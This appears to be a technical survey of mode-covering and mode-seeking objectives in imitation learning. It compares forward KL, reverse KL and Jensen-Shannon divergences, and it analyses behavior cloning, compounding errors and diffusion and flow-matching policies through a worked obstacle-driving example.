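# Mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives in imitation learning

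## What an imitation objective measures

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. The people or agents in the recordings, such as drivers, robot operators, or the writers of a language model's training text, are called demonstrators. The learner gets no score for doing the task well. Engineers use this method when nobody can define such a score, or when a learner would rarely find good behavior on its own.

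Demonstrators differ from one another, sometimes for harmless reasons, since two ways around an obstacle may be equally good. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) also lists clumsy control interfaces and differences in skill and preference as causes. If a learner cannot reproduce all of this variety, the errors it makes depend largely on its training objective, the formula that measures how far its behavior is from the demonstrators'.

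Researchers classify imitation objectives by the errors they lead to. A mode is a cluster of similar behaviors with a large share of the probability, such as passing an obstacle on the left. A mode-covering objective tends to produce a learner that gives probability to every demonstrated mode, even if it also gives some to actions between modes that no demonstrator would take. A mode-seeking objective tends to produce a learner that stays within some modes and omits others. The practical question is which learner is easier to predict and keep within bounds when its demonstrators vary widely.

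### Policies and the demonstrator mixture

At each step the learner observes a state $s$, such as a car's position and speed, and takes an action $a$. Its policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives each action a probability in each state. A run of the policy leaves a trajectory $\tau=(s_0,a_1,s_1,\dots,a_T,s_T)$, whose probability is

$$\rho_\pi(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_{t-1})\,p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_t).$$

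Here $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $p$ describes how the environment responds to an action. Only the factors $\pi(a_t\mid s_{t-1})$ depend on the policy.

Trajectories are unwieldy, because their number grows exponentially with their length. Many methods therefore work with the state-action distribution, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action and ignores the order of the visits. Ke and colleagues average it over the steps of a trajectory. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, call it the occupancy measure and use a discount factor $\gamma<1$ that makes later steps count for less:

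$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

With several demonstrators, the usual practice is to pool the recordings. If demonstrator $i$ behaves according to the distribution $P_i$ and supplied a share $w_i$ of the data, the learner's target is the demonstrator mixture

$$P=\sum_i w_iP_i .$$

Each person's weight in the mixture depends on how much data they recorded, so someone who supplied twice as many hours counts twice as much, whether or not anybody meant to favor that person. The mixture also doesn't show who did what. A crash rate of 1% can come from one driver who supplied a hundredth of the data and always crashes, or from a hundred ordinary drivers who each crash once in a hundred passes.

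A single policy can match the state-action distribution of a mixture of demonstrators. Ho and Ermon restate a known result that the valid occupancy measures are exactly the nonnegative solutions of a set of linear equations, which require the visits to each state to equal the arrivals there. A weighted average of solutions is also a solution, so the mixture's state-action distribution is valid too. Exactly one policy produces it, the one that takes each action in a state as often as the pooled demonstrators took it there. The learner's policy class, the set of policies its model can represent, may not contain that policy.

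### Which mistake each divergence penalizes

A divergence is a number that is zero when two distributions agree and positive when they differ. Write $Q$ for the learner's distribution. The divergences in this literature mostly belong to one family, the f-divergences:

$$D_f(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[f(u)\big],\qquad u=P(x)/Q(x),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}$ is the average over the learner's behavior, $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, and $x$ can be an action, a state-action pair or a whole trajectory. Ke and colleagues use this order of arguments. Some papers turn the ratio the other way up, so the same $f$ can stand for forward KL in one and reverse KL in another.

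Forward KL (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler) averages the log ratio over demonstrated behavior, and reverse KL averages the opposite log ratio over the learner's own behavior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} .$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the two sides alike. It compares each with their midpoint $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$ and averages the results:

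$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M).$$

With natural logarithms, all of these come out in units called nats.

A learner can err by omitting something that demonstrators do or by adding something that they don't. We can see how each formula treats these errors by moving one probability toward zero while holding the other fixed.

| Divergence | $f(u)$ | Omission: $Q(x)\to0$ | Invention: $P(x)\to0$ |
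|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $u\log u$ | term grows without limit | term tends to 0 |
| Reverse KL | $-\log u$ | term tends to 0 | term grows without limit |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac12\left[u\log u-(u+1)\log\tfrac{u+1}{2}\right]$ | term tends to about $0.35\,P(x)$ | term tends to about $0.35\,Q(x)$ |

Minka's *Divergence measures and message passing* (2005), a report on approximating complicated probability models with simple ones, describes the same asymmetry in terms of false positives and false negatives. Reverse KL is "zero-forcing" because it requires $Q$ to be zero wherever $P$ is, which rules out false positives. Forward KL is "inclusive" because it requires $Q$ to be positive wherever $P$ is, which rules out false negatives. The Jensen-Shannon divergence imposes neither requirement, since it can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69.

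Reverse KL penalizes a learner for dropping a mode, even though the dropped mode's own term is the zero shown in the reverse-KL row. Probabilities add to one, so the probability removed from that mode must go to other outcomes, and the excess there raises the total. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on tuning image-generating models, correctly points out that an outcome with zero probability under the learner contributes nothing, but wrongly concludes that a policy can collapse to a single mode without penalty.

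*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, has the exact price. Suppose $P$ consists of components that do not overlap, component $j$ has weight $\pi_j$ and distribution $P_j$, and the learner's distribution $Q_j$ stays inside component $j$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_j\|P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q_j\|P_j)-\log \pi_j .$$

Under reverse KL, a learner that copies a 60% component perfectly and drops everything else therefore has a loss of $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51 nats. If it copied only a 1% component, the loss would be 4.6 nats. The penalty for omission is finite and depends on the weight of what the learner kept, regardless of how many modes it lost or how varied they were.

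### The obstacle example

Ke and colleagues motivate their analysis with a racing driver who sometimes steers left of an obstacle and sometimes right, and a learner that interpolates between the two and drives into the obstacle. To make the formulas concrete, we can treat the pass as one decision with three outcomes. The pooled demonstrators go left 60% of the time, go right 39% and crash 1%. The learner's policy class contains only two policies, "commit left" and "spread".

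| | Left | Crash | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 60% | 1% | 39% | | | |
| Commit left | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.13 | **0.44** | 0.138 |
| Spread | 35% | 30% | 35% | **0.33** | 0.79 | **0.103** |

Forward KL is lower for spread, the policy that crashes in three passes out of ten, than for commit left. Commit left neglects the right-hand pass, which adds $0.39\log(0.39/0.01)$, about 1.43, to its forward KL, while its surplus on the left subtracts 0.29. For spread, the crash term is $0.01\log(0.01/0.30)$, about $-0.03$, so a thirtyfold excess of crashes slightly lowers the sum. Those crashes raise forward KL only indirectly, by taking probability away from the left and the right.

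Under reverse KL, the same excess contributes $0.30\log(0.30/0.01)$, about 1.02, and dominates the total for spread. For commit left, the surplus on the left contributes 0.48, and the term for the right subtracts a little.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence selects the same policy as forward KL here, but by a small margin. If the spread policy crashed 40% of the time and split the rest evenly, its Jensen-Shannon divergence would rise to 0.147, and that objective would select commit left instead. Its forward KL would rise only to 0.48, so forward KL would still select spread. This is consistent with Ke and colleagues' general point that the Jensen-Shannon divergence may be mode-covering or mode-seeking, depending on the task, the demonstrations and where optimization starts.

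So of the three measures, only reverse KL selects the policy that rarely crashes. But none of the formulas includes a penalty for crashing. Reverse KL disfavors crashing here because crashes are rare in the data, and it would disfavor a rare act of good driving just as much.

Reverse KL doesn't always favor commitment, either. Replacing commit left with "commit right" (1% left, 1% crash, 98% right) gives a reverse KL of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for spread, so the learner would choose spread and crash more often. The right-hand mode, at 39% of the data, is too small to favor commitment when crashes make up 1%. If the demonstrators crashed only once in ten thousand passes, with the difference going to the right-hand pass, spread's reverse KL would rise to about 2.2, and commit right would have a much lower reverse KL than spread. Spread's forward KL would barely change, from 0.33 to 0.38.

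### Direction, and whose states

The obstacle example involves a single decision. For a longer task, the objective must also specify the states in which to compare the two policies, and this choice is often confused with the direction of the divergence.

The mix-up has a mathematical origin. Take the log ratio of a trajectory's probability under the demonstrators and under the learner. Both act in the same environment, so the starting-state and environment factors cancel, and what remains is a sum over steps of log ratios between action probabilities. A KL divergence averages that sum over its first argument, which gives

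$$\mathrm{KL}(P(\tau)\|Q(\tau))=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid s_t))\big],$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q(\tau)\|P(\tau))=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s_t))\big].$$

Forward KL over trajectories is thus forward KL over actions in the states the demonstrators visited. Ke and colleagues show that minimizing it is the same as behavior cloning, which maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrators' actions in those states. Reverse KL over trajectories is reverse KL over actions in the states the learner visits, so computing it requires running the learner and having some way to know what the demonstrators would have done in those states.

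Other pairings are also possible when the objective is a sum over steps. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) lays out all four combinations for distillation, in which a small language model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In this setting, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

| | Demonstrators' states | Learner's states |
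|---|---|---|
| Forward KL at each step | behavior cloning | DAgger-style training, in which the demonstrator labels states the learner reached |
| Reverse KL at each step | reverse KL on stored data | reverse KL over trajectories |

The direction of the KL divergence and the source of the training states have separate effects. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, varied them independently and measured the student's entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. Forward KL raised the entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and for both sources of states. The source of states had an effect two to three times smaller. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that direction largely governed entropy, while training on the student's own states mainly improved accuracy. A single teacher whose probabilities are all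 available is much easier to imitate than a crowd of human demonstrators, but the separation should carry over to human data because it comes from the formulas.

Measuring imitation on the states the learner visits does not by itself keep the learner near the demonstrators. Ke and colleagues describe a racetrack on which the learner immediately drives off the track onto the grass, and from then on does exactly what the demonstrator would do there. DAgger-style training counts every step after the first as perfect imitation.

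A learner's early actions determine which states it reaches later, so the full gradient of trajectory-level reverse KL includes credit for steering toward states where the later divergence terms are small. Zucchet and Linderman note that most distillation code leaves this part out because estimating it is noisy and takes a lot of compute. The gradient then accounts only for the immediate divergence at each step.

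Objectives on the state-action distribution sit between single actions and whole trajectories. Forward KL at this level splits into two parts,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_P(s,a)\|\rho_Q(s,a))=\mathrm{KL}(\rho_P(s)\|\rho_Q(s))+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_P}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P(\cdot\mid s)\|Q(\cdot\mid s))\big],$$

and behavior cloning minimizes only the last one. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, draw the consequence for comparisons between cloning and adversarial methods such as GAIL and AIRL, which train the learner against a classifier. The adversarial methods use a different divergence and also match how often the demonstrators visit each state. A win for either side therefore says little about direction alone.

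A policy can match the demonstrators' state-action distribution without matching their trajectories. Ke and colleagues prove that a divergence between state-action distributions is never larger than the same divergence between trajectories. Suppose a road has two obstacles, half the demonstrators pass both on the left and half pass both on the right, and the car returns to the middle of the lane in between. The policy that matches the pooled state-action distribution chooses left or right with equal probability at each obstacle, independently of its earlier choice. Half of its trips pass one obstacle on the left and the other on the right, which no demonstrator did. The state-action divergence is zero, the forward KL over trajectories is $\log 2$, and the reverse KL over trajectories is infinite. The per-step formulas above give those trajectory values only if the state includes the earlier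 choice. This matters with pooled demonstrators because a person's past actions are evidence of who is driving.

### When the choice makes no difference

All these divergences are zero when $Q$ equals $P$. If the policy class contains $P$, the data are unlimited and training finds the minimum, an engineer can pick any of them and get the same behavior. (Policies may still differ in states that nobody reaches.)

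Near that shared minimum even the path is the same. Zucchet and Linderman show that with the source of states held fixed, forward and reverse KL have the same gradient to first order when the learner is close to its target. Both reduce to the same quadratic,

$$\frac12\sum_x\frac{(Q(x)-P(x))^2}{P(x)},$$

and differ only in higher-order terms. They add a condition that is stricter than it looks: the ratio of $Q$ to $P$ must be close to one for every action, including the rare ones. A small average divergence is not enough. In the obstacle example, a learner that moves three percentage points from left to right has a divergence of 0.0019 in either direction. One that moves the same three points from left to crash, and so crashes four times as often as the demonstrators, has a forward KL of 0.017 and a reverse KL of 0.026. Both numbers are small, yet the two objectives already disagree by half.

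Real learners fall short of the ideal in each of its three conditions. Minka gives an example of a limited policy class, in which two yes-or-no quantities are both "yes" three quarters of the time and both "no" otherwise. For example, these could describe a driver who either brakes and swerves or does neither, imitated by a policy that has to set the brake and the wheel independently. Under forward KL, the best such policy gets each control's frequency right but does one without the other three eighths of the time. Under reverse KL, the best policy always brakes and swerves. Minka concludes that no approximation "is inherently superior" and that the choice depends on which properties of $P$ one wants to preserve.

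Limited data affects forward and reverse KL differently. Ho and Ermon observe that in a large environment, a finite set of recordings leaves most state-action pairs at zero, so exact matching would forbid them just because they weren't recorded. If the true crash rate is 1%, there is about a 60% chance that none of 50 recorded passes of the obstacle shows a crash. If none does, an engineer who uses the recorded frequencies as $P$ gets an infinite reverse KL for both commit left and spread, and can no longer tell them apart. Forward KL stays finite. Up to a constant that does not depend on the learner, it can be estimated from the recorded actions and the learner's probabilities for them, whereas reverse KL requires an estimate of how likely the demonstrators were to take the learner's actions. Ke and colleagues, who prefer reverse KL, acknowledge that forward KL is the only one of these divergences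 they can measure directly and that their reverse-KL method minimizes an estimated lower bound.

Optimization can also fail. In Minka's example, reverse KL has two local minima, one for each mode, so a learner that starts near the smaller mode can settle there even though fitting the larger one would give a lower divergence.

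## Behavior cloning and forward KL

Behavior cloning needs no access to the environment or the demonstrators once the recordings exist, which is a large part of its appeal.

### From likelihood to forward KL

Suppose the recordings contain $N$ pairs of state and action, $(s_i,a_i)$. Behavior cloning looks for the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable, so it maximizes the product of the probabilities $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into a loss:

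$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i).$$

With unlimited recordings, this average becomes an expectation over the pooled demonstrators $P$. Adding and subtracting $\log P(a\mid s)$ splits it into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[H(P(\cdot\mid s))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big],$$

where $H(P)=-\sum_a P(a)\log P(a)$ is the entropy of the demonstrators' actions in one state. No choice of policy changes the entropy term. Minimizing the cloning loss is therefore the same as minimizing forward KL in the states the demonstrators visited, as Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, also note.

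The loss is hard to interpret because the entropy term is unknown. A loss of 1.2 nats could come from a perfect copy of demonstrators whose actions vary widely or a poor copy of consistent ones.

### A Gaussian policy averages the modes

Many robot policies output a continuous action, such as a steering angle, drawn from a single Gaussian with mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The loss for one recorded action is then

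$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{(a-\mu(s))^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma+\text{constant}.$$

If $\sigma$ is fixed, this is squared error, and the best $\mu(s)$ is the average of the actions that demonstrators took in state $s$.

In the obstacle example, 60% of passes went left, 39% went right and 1% crashed. Let the action be the car's sideways position, with left at −1 m, right at +1 m and crashes at 0, and let the obstacle extend from −0.5 m to +0.5 m. A policy trained with squared error steers to −0.21 m and hits the obstacle every time. If training also adjusts $\sigma$, the best value is 0.97 m, and a car that samples from this Gaussian hits the obstacle in 38% of passes. In another 13%, it goes more than 1.5 m to the left or right, farther than any demonstrator went.

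Datres and colleagues point out that the mean usually lies in none of the modes. Their example is a robot arm that can reach the same point with its joints in quite different positions. Averaging the joint angles can produce a pose that misses the point. *ABC*, a paper on adversarial behavioral cloning, calls this behavior mean-seeking and attributes it to the maximum-likelihood objective. The Gaussian policy is equally responsible, because forward KL requires the policy to cover both modes, and a distribution with a single peak can do that only by covering the space between them. Diffusion and latent-variable policies can represent several peaks, so the same loss does not force them to average.

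*Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests cloning among obstacles in simulation. A planner with the full map generated about 10,000 routes, but the learners' input covered only a three-meter square around the robot. A policy cloned with squared error collided in 56% of trials with familiar numbers of obstacles and in 80% of trials on new, mostly more crowded maps. Its heading never jumped from one step to the next, which is consistent with averaging. But two policies that can represent several modes collided about as often, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proven what caused each collision.

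Their ablations are more informative. They computed the possible passages between obstacles from geometry and gave them to a single network as extra input. The network still collided in 60% of the familiar trials and 84% of the new ones. When one network first chose a passage and another learned the demonstrated action for that passage, the collision rates fell to 26% and 31%.

Averaging hurts only when demonstrators disagree in the same observed state. Datres and colleagues found little such disagreement in standard robot simulation benchmarks, where deterministic regression remained competitive.

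### A flexible softmax policy copies the mixture

Language models and many game-playing agents choose from a finite list of actions. The network gives each action a score $z_a(s)$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(s)}} .$$

In a given state, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the score $z_a$ is $\pi(a\mid s)-P(a\mid s)$. If the network can set the scores of each state freely, training lowers the score of any action the policy takes more often than the demonstrators and raises the score of any action it takes less often, until the two distributions match. A clone of the drivers in the obstacle example goes left 60% of the time, goes right 39%, and crashes 1%. Left and right are separate actions with their own scores, so covering both puts no extra probability on the crash.

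Cloning copies poor demonstrators as faithfully as good ones. Suppose 5% of the recordings come from reckless drivers who cut in at every junction, and the other drivers never do. The clone will cut in at about 5% of junctions. The share can differ from state to state, because

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\rho_i(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_i w_i\,\rho_i(s)},$$

where $w_i$ is demonstrator $i$'s share of the data and $\rho_i(s)$ is how often that demonstrator visits $s$. If only reckless drivers ever go through a town at 120 km/h, a clone that finds itself at that speed will drive just as they do.

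How the reckless acts are spread over trips depends on what the state contains. If it includes the trip so far, a clone that has cut in once is in a state only reckless drivers reached, so it continues to cut in. About 5% of its trips are then reckless throughout, as in the data. If the state includes only the current junction, the clone cuts in with 5% probability at each junction independently, and 64% of trips with 20 junctions include at least one cut-in. The average rate is 5% either way, but in the second case most passengers experience some reckless driving, compared with one in twenty with the original drivers.

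### With too little capacity, the clone is more random on average

A network usually has too few parameters to set the scores in every state separately. Zucchet and Linderman study this with a toy student, a single softmax layer that must reproduce a different next-token distribution for each of many contexts. The student matches its teacher when there are few contexts, but when there are too many, forward KL always gives it a higher average entropy than the teacher.

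They prove that this happens for any policy with a softmax head that training has brought to a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters no longer alter the loss to first order. Multiply all the scores by $1+\varepsilon$, which a network can do by scaling its last layer. In state $s$, the loss changes at the rate

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,z_a(s)-\sum_a P(a\mid s)\,z_a(s).$$

At a stationary point, the average of this rate over states is zero, so the two sums have equal averages. Since $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ equals $z_a(s)$ minus a term that is the same for every action in that state, we can replace $z_a(s)$ by $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ in both sums. After a change of sign, the sum over $\pi$ is the policy's entropy and the sum over $P$ is the cloning loss. The loss splits as before, which gives

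$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]=\mathbb{E}_s\big[H(P(\cdot\mid s))\big]+\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(P(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

An imperfect clone is more random on average than its demonstrators, because its average entropy exceeds theirs by exactly the KL that remains after training, and KL is never negative. Intuitively, if the policy were overconfident on average, shrinking all its scores would reduce the loss, so training would not have converged to it.

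Suppose narrow and wide roads look the same on camera. Every demonstrator passes the obstacle on the left on narrow roads, while on wide roads half pass on the left and half on the right. If both kinds of road are equally common, the clone that best fits the demonstrations passes on the left 75% of the time on each.

| | Demonstrators go left | Clone goes left | Demonstrators' entropy | Remaining KL | Clone's entropy |
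|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow road | 100% | 75% | 0 | 0.288 | 0.562 |
| Wide road | 50% | 75% | 0.693 | 0.144 | 0.562 |
| Average | | | 0.347 | 0.216 | 0.562 |

The average row satisfies the identity, but neither road does on its own. The clone is less random than the demonstrators on the wide road, and it goes right a quarter of the time on the narrow road, where no demonstrator did. Zucchet and Linderman show that the identity would hold in each state if the network could also scale each state's scores independently.

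They checked the result on OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. Nobody knows the entropy of the distribution of human text, but the identity also implies that a model's entropy equals its training loss, and both can be measured. The two agreed closely at every model size on the data each model was last trained on. Larger models had lower loss and correspondingly lower entropy.

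Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models leak probability outside the support of the data rather than becoming overconfident. The identity rules out overconfidence on average, but it doesn't show that the extra entropy comes from actions outside the support. A policy that turns a 90/10 split between two actions into 80/20 has more entropy without taking any new action.

The identity applies to the training data at the end of training. After fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected set of texts), the identity no longer held on OLMo 2's original pretraining data. With a limited set of recordings, $P$ is the recorded frequencies. If each state occurs only once, those frequencies have zero entropy, and a network large enough to memorize them can become almost deterministic even though its demonstrators were not.

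### States the demonstrators never visit

The cloning loss also averages only over the states the demonstrators visited, so two policies that agree in all of those states have the same loss, however differently they act elsewhere. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), fitting an expert's actions guarantees a match only around the expert's trajectories. The surplus randomness makes this problem more serious, because actions that no demonstrator took often lead to states outside the demonstrations.

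The classical analysis supposes that a clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the demonstrator's states, and that after its first error it is lost for the rest of the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the short derivation. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and ruins the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected loss is

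$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\le\;\min\{T,\ \epsilon T^2\}.$$

With an error rate of 0.1%, the clone loses about 5 steps of a 100-step task, but 368 steps of a 1,000-step task. If it could recover immediately from each error, it would lose one step in a thousand.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do reach this quadratic growth. Their remedy, DAgger, has the demonstrator label the states that the learner reaches, adds them to the data, and trains the learner again. If a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total loss when the demonstrator takes over afterwards, a learner with error rate $\epsilon$ in the states it reaches does worse than the demonstrator by at most $uT\epsilon$. This is a large improvement when the demonstrator can recover quickly,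 but the advantage disappears when one mistake is fatal, because $u$ can then be as large as $T$.

### What the log loss guarantees

For years, this argument was the standard case against cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that it applies to cloning methods that count wrong actions step by step, and that under certain conditions it does not apply to cloning with the log loss.

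Since the environment's factors do not depend on the policy, cloning with the log loss is maximum likelihood over whole trajectories. Standard theory then bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's trajectories and the demonstrator's. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau\Big(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\Big)^2\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. The length $T$ does not appear.

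If the demonstrator is deterministic, the clone's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most $4R\,D^2$, where $R$ is the range of possible total rewards. The proof uses the fact that the clone and the demonstrator go through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of any disagreement during a run is the same whichever is in control. With a million policies, 10,000 recordings and $\delta=0.05$, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of the reward range, for tasks of any length.

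This result is consistent with the quadratic bound because the two start from different quantities. The classical argument holds the error rate per step fixed as the task grows longer. Foster and colleagues bound the chance of an error anywhere in the run, so meeting the same bound on a longer task requires a lower error rate per step.

Because pooled demonstrators are not deterministic, the main term of the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$. Halving the shortfall then takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. The term $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expected reward depends on which action the demonstrators take. A mixture of careful and reckless driving increases $\sigma^2$ and so slows learning, but variety among equally good actions, such as passing on the left or the right, does not.

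The guarantee also requires that the policy class contain the demonstrator's policy and that the complexity of the class not grow with $T$. A class with a separate policy for each step brings back the extra factor of $T$. Foster and colleagues prove that, under the guarantee's conditions, even a method that can query the demonstrator during training cannot improve on the log-loss bound for every policy class.

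Experiments tested the theory with demonstrators that were each a single trained network and clones that had the same architecture. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, the clones' shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex policy.

### When the policy class lacks the demonstrators' behavior

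With human data, the hardest requirement to meet is that the policy class contain the demonstrators' policy. For example, a policy that sees only the current junction cannot represent a pool of drivers whose habits persist through a trip. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) construct cases with such misspecified classes in which the best available policy has a squared Hellinger distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the demonstrators. Even with unlimited data, cloning selects a policy whose squared distance is on the order of $\varepsilon^2T$, up to the maximum, so the error again depends on the length $T$.

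Without a lower limit on the policies' probabilities, the result can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the class in the obstacle example contains only the spread policy, which crashes in 30% of passes, and a policy that goes left 61% of the time, right 39%, and never crashes. The policy that never crashes is far closer to the demonstrators, with a squared Hellinger distance of 0.010 against 0.235. But if the recordings contain even one crash, this policy assigns them zero likelihood, and cloning selects the spread policy. In this extreme case of mode covering, one rare action in the data rules out an otherwise excellent policy.

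Rohatgi and colleagues describe an alternative, the rho-estimator, that replaces the logarithm with a function bounded between −1 and 1, which limits the weight of any single unexpected action. It comes within a constant factor of the best policy in the class, regardless of $T$. However, it must compare each policy with every other policy over whole trajectories, which is impractical for large networks.

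They also prove that any method that sums separate losses for each step can be worse than the best policy by a factor proportional to $T$. This includes reverse KL computed at each step in the demonstrators' states, so switching to it would not remove the problem. In their construction, though, the best policy's distance is only $2^{-T}$, so the theorem doesn't establish how large the factor is for realistic mismatches.

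*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also suggests, based on experiments, that misspecification may be the main cause of compounding errors, more than a shortage of data. It trained simulated bodies to imitate experts in partially observable tasks, where the learner lacks some information about the environment. Cloning became markedly worse as tasks grew longer, and DAgger less so. By contrast, Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on length in similar tasks with a well-specified class.

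All these guarantees compare the clone with the pooled demonstrators, including the poor ones. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a learner that should match a clean demonstrator using recordings in which noise replaces each action with probability $\eta$. Ordinary cloning converges to the noisy behavior. Even if an engineer knows the noise exactly and corrects for it, the number of recordings needed can grow as $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, and no method limited to recordings avoids this in the worst case. For 5% noise and $T = 100$ steps, that factor is about 190.

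In one test, small networks were trained to add 31 numbers step by step by imitating a teacher that had a 20% chance of making an error at each token. The networks learned nothing from behavior cloning. Standard on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student samples, failed with both forward and reverse KL. The methods that reached perfect accuracy queried the teacher on text that the student produced by always choosing its most likely token.

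The exponential growth arises because this kind of noise affects almost every recording. If each step has a 5% chance of noise, fewer than 1% of 100-step recordings have none. If instead the same 5% of drivers are always reckless, 95% of the recordings are clean, but the engineer still needs a way to tell which ones.

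## Diffusion and latent-variable policies that are meant to cover every mode

A policy with a single Gaussian peak averages the modes of its demonstrators. Robotics researchers have tried to avoid this by giving the policy a random vector as an extra input, so that one observation can lead to different actions even if the rest of the computation is deterministic. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, attribute the variety in one such policy's actions to its random starting point, since its squared-error loss would otherwise average the modes too. In most of this work, an action is a chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the policy outputs at once.

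### From noise to actions

In a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), the random vector is a short code $z$. During training, an encoder receives the state and the demonstrated action and outputs a distribution $q(z\mid a,s)$ over codes, and a decoder reconstructs the action from the code and the state. A deployed policy has no demonstrated action to encode, so it draws the code from a prior $p(z\mid s)$, often a standard Gaussian. The loss for one recorded action is

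$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\text{reconstruction error}\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid a,s)\,\|\,p(z\mid s)\big).$$

The second term keeps the training codes close to the ones the prior will supply.

A diffusion policy starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. To train it, an engineer adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to a demonstrated action and has a network predict that noise:

$$a_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,a+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \text{loss}=\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(a_k,k,s)-\varepsilon\big\|^2 .$$

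The constant $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as the noise level $k$ rises. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean action, because the network also receives the noisy action. To act, the policy draws Gaussian noise, then repeatedly estimates the clean action and moves part of the way toward it, lowering the noise level at each step. Some samplers add a little fresh noise at each step, while others are deterministic after the first draw.

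A diffusion policy trained with squared error still predicts averages, but what it averages over changes with the noise level. Suppose half the demonstrators pass an obstacle at −1 m and half at +1 m. Given a noisy position $x$, the best estimate of the clean one is $\tanh\!\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x/(1-\bar\alpha_k)\big)$. For $x=0.3$ m, this is 0.1 m under heavy noise ($\bar\alpha_k=0.1$), where either side could have produced the input. Under light noise ($\bar\alpha_k=0.9$), it is 0.99 m, almost exactly the +1 m pass. An accurate network's predictions therefore start near the average of the two sides and move toward one of them as the noise falls.

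Flow matching uses a straight line in place of the noise schedule. For a noise vector $u$, a demonstrated action $a$ and a time $r$ between 0 and 1, the network learns the velocity along the line from one to the other:

$$a_r=(1-r)\,u+r\,a,\qquad \text{loss}=\big\|v_\theta(a_r,r,s)-(a-u)\big\|^2 .$$

The policy draws $u$ and follows the predicted velocity from $r=0$ to $r=1$, often in about ten steps. Lines to different modes cross, and where they cross the best prediction is again the average of their velocities.

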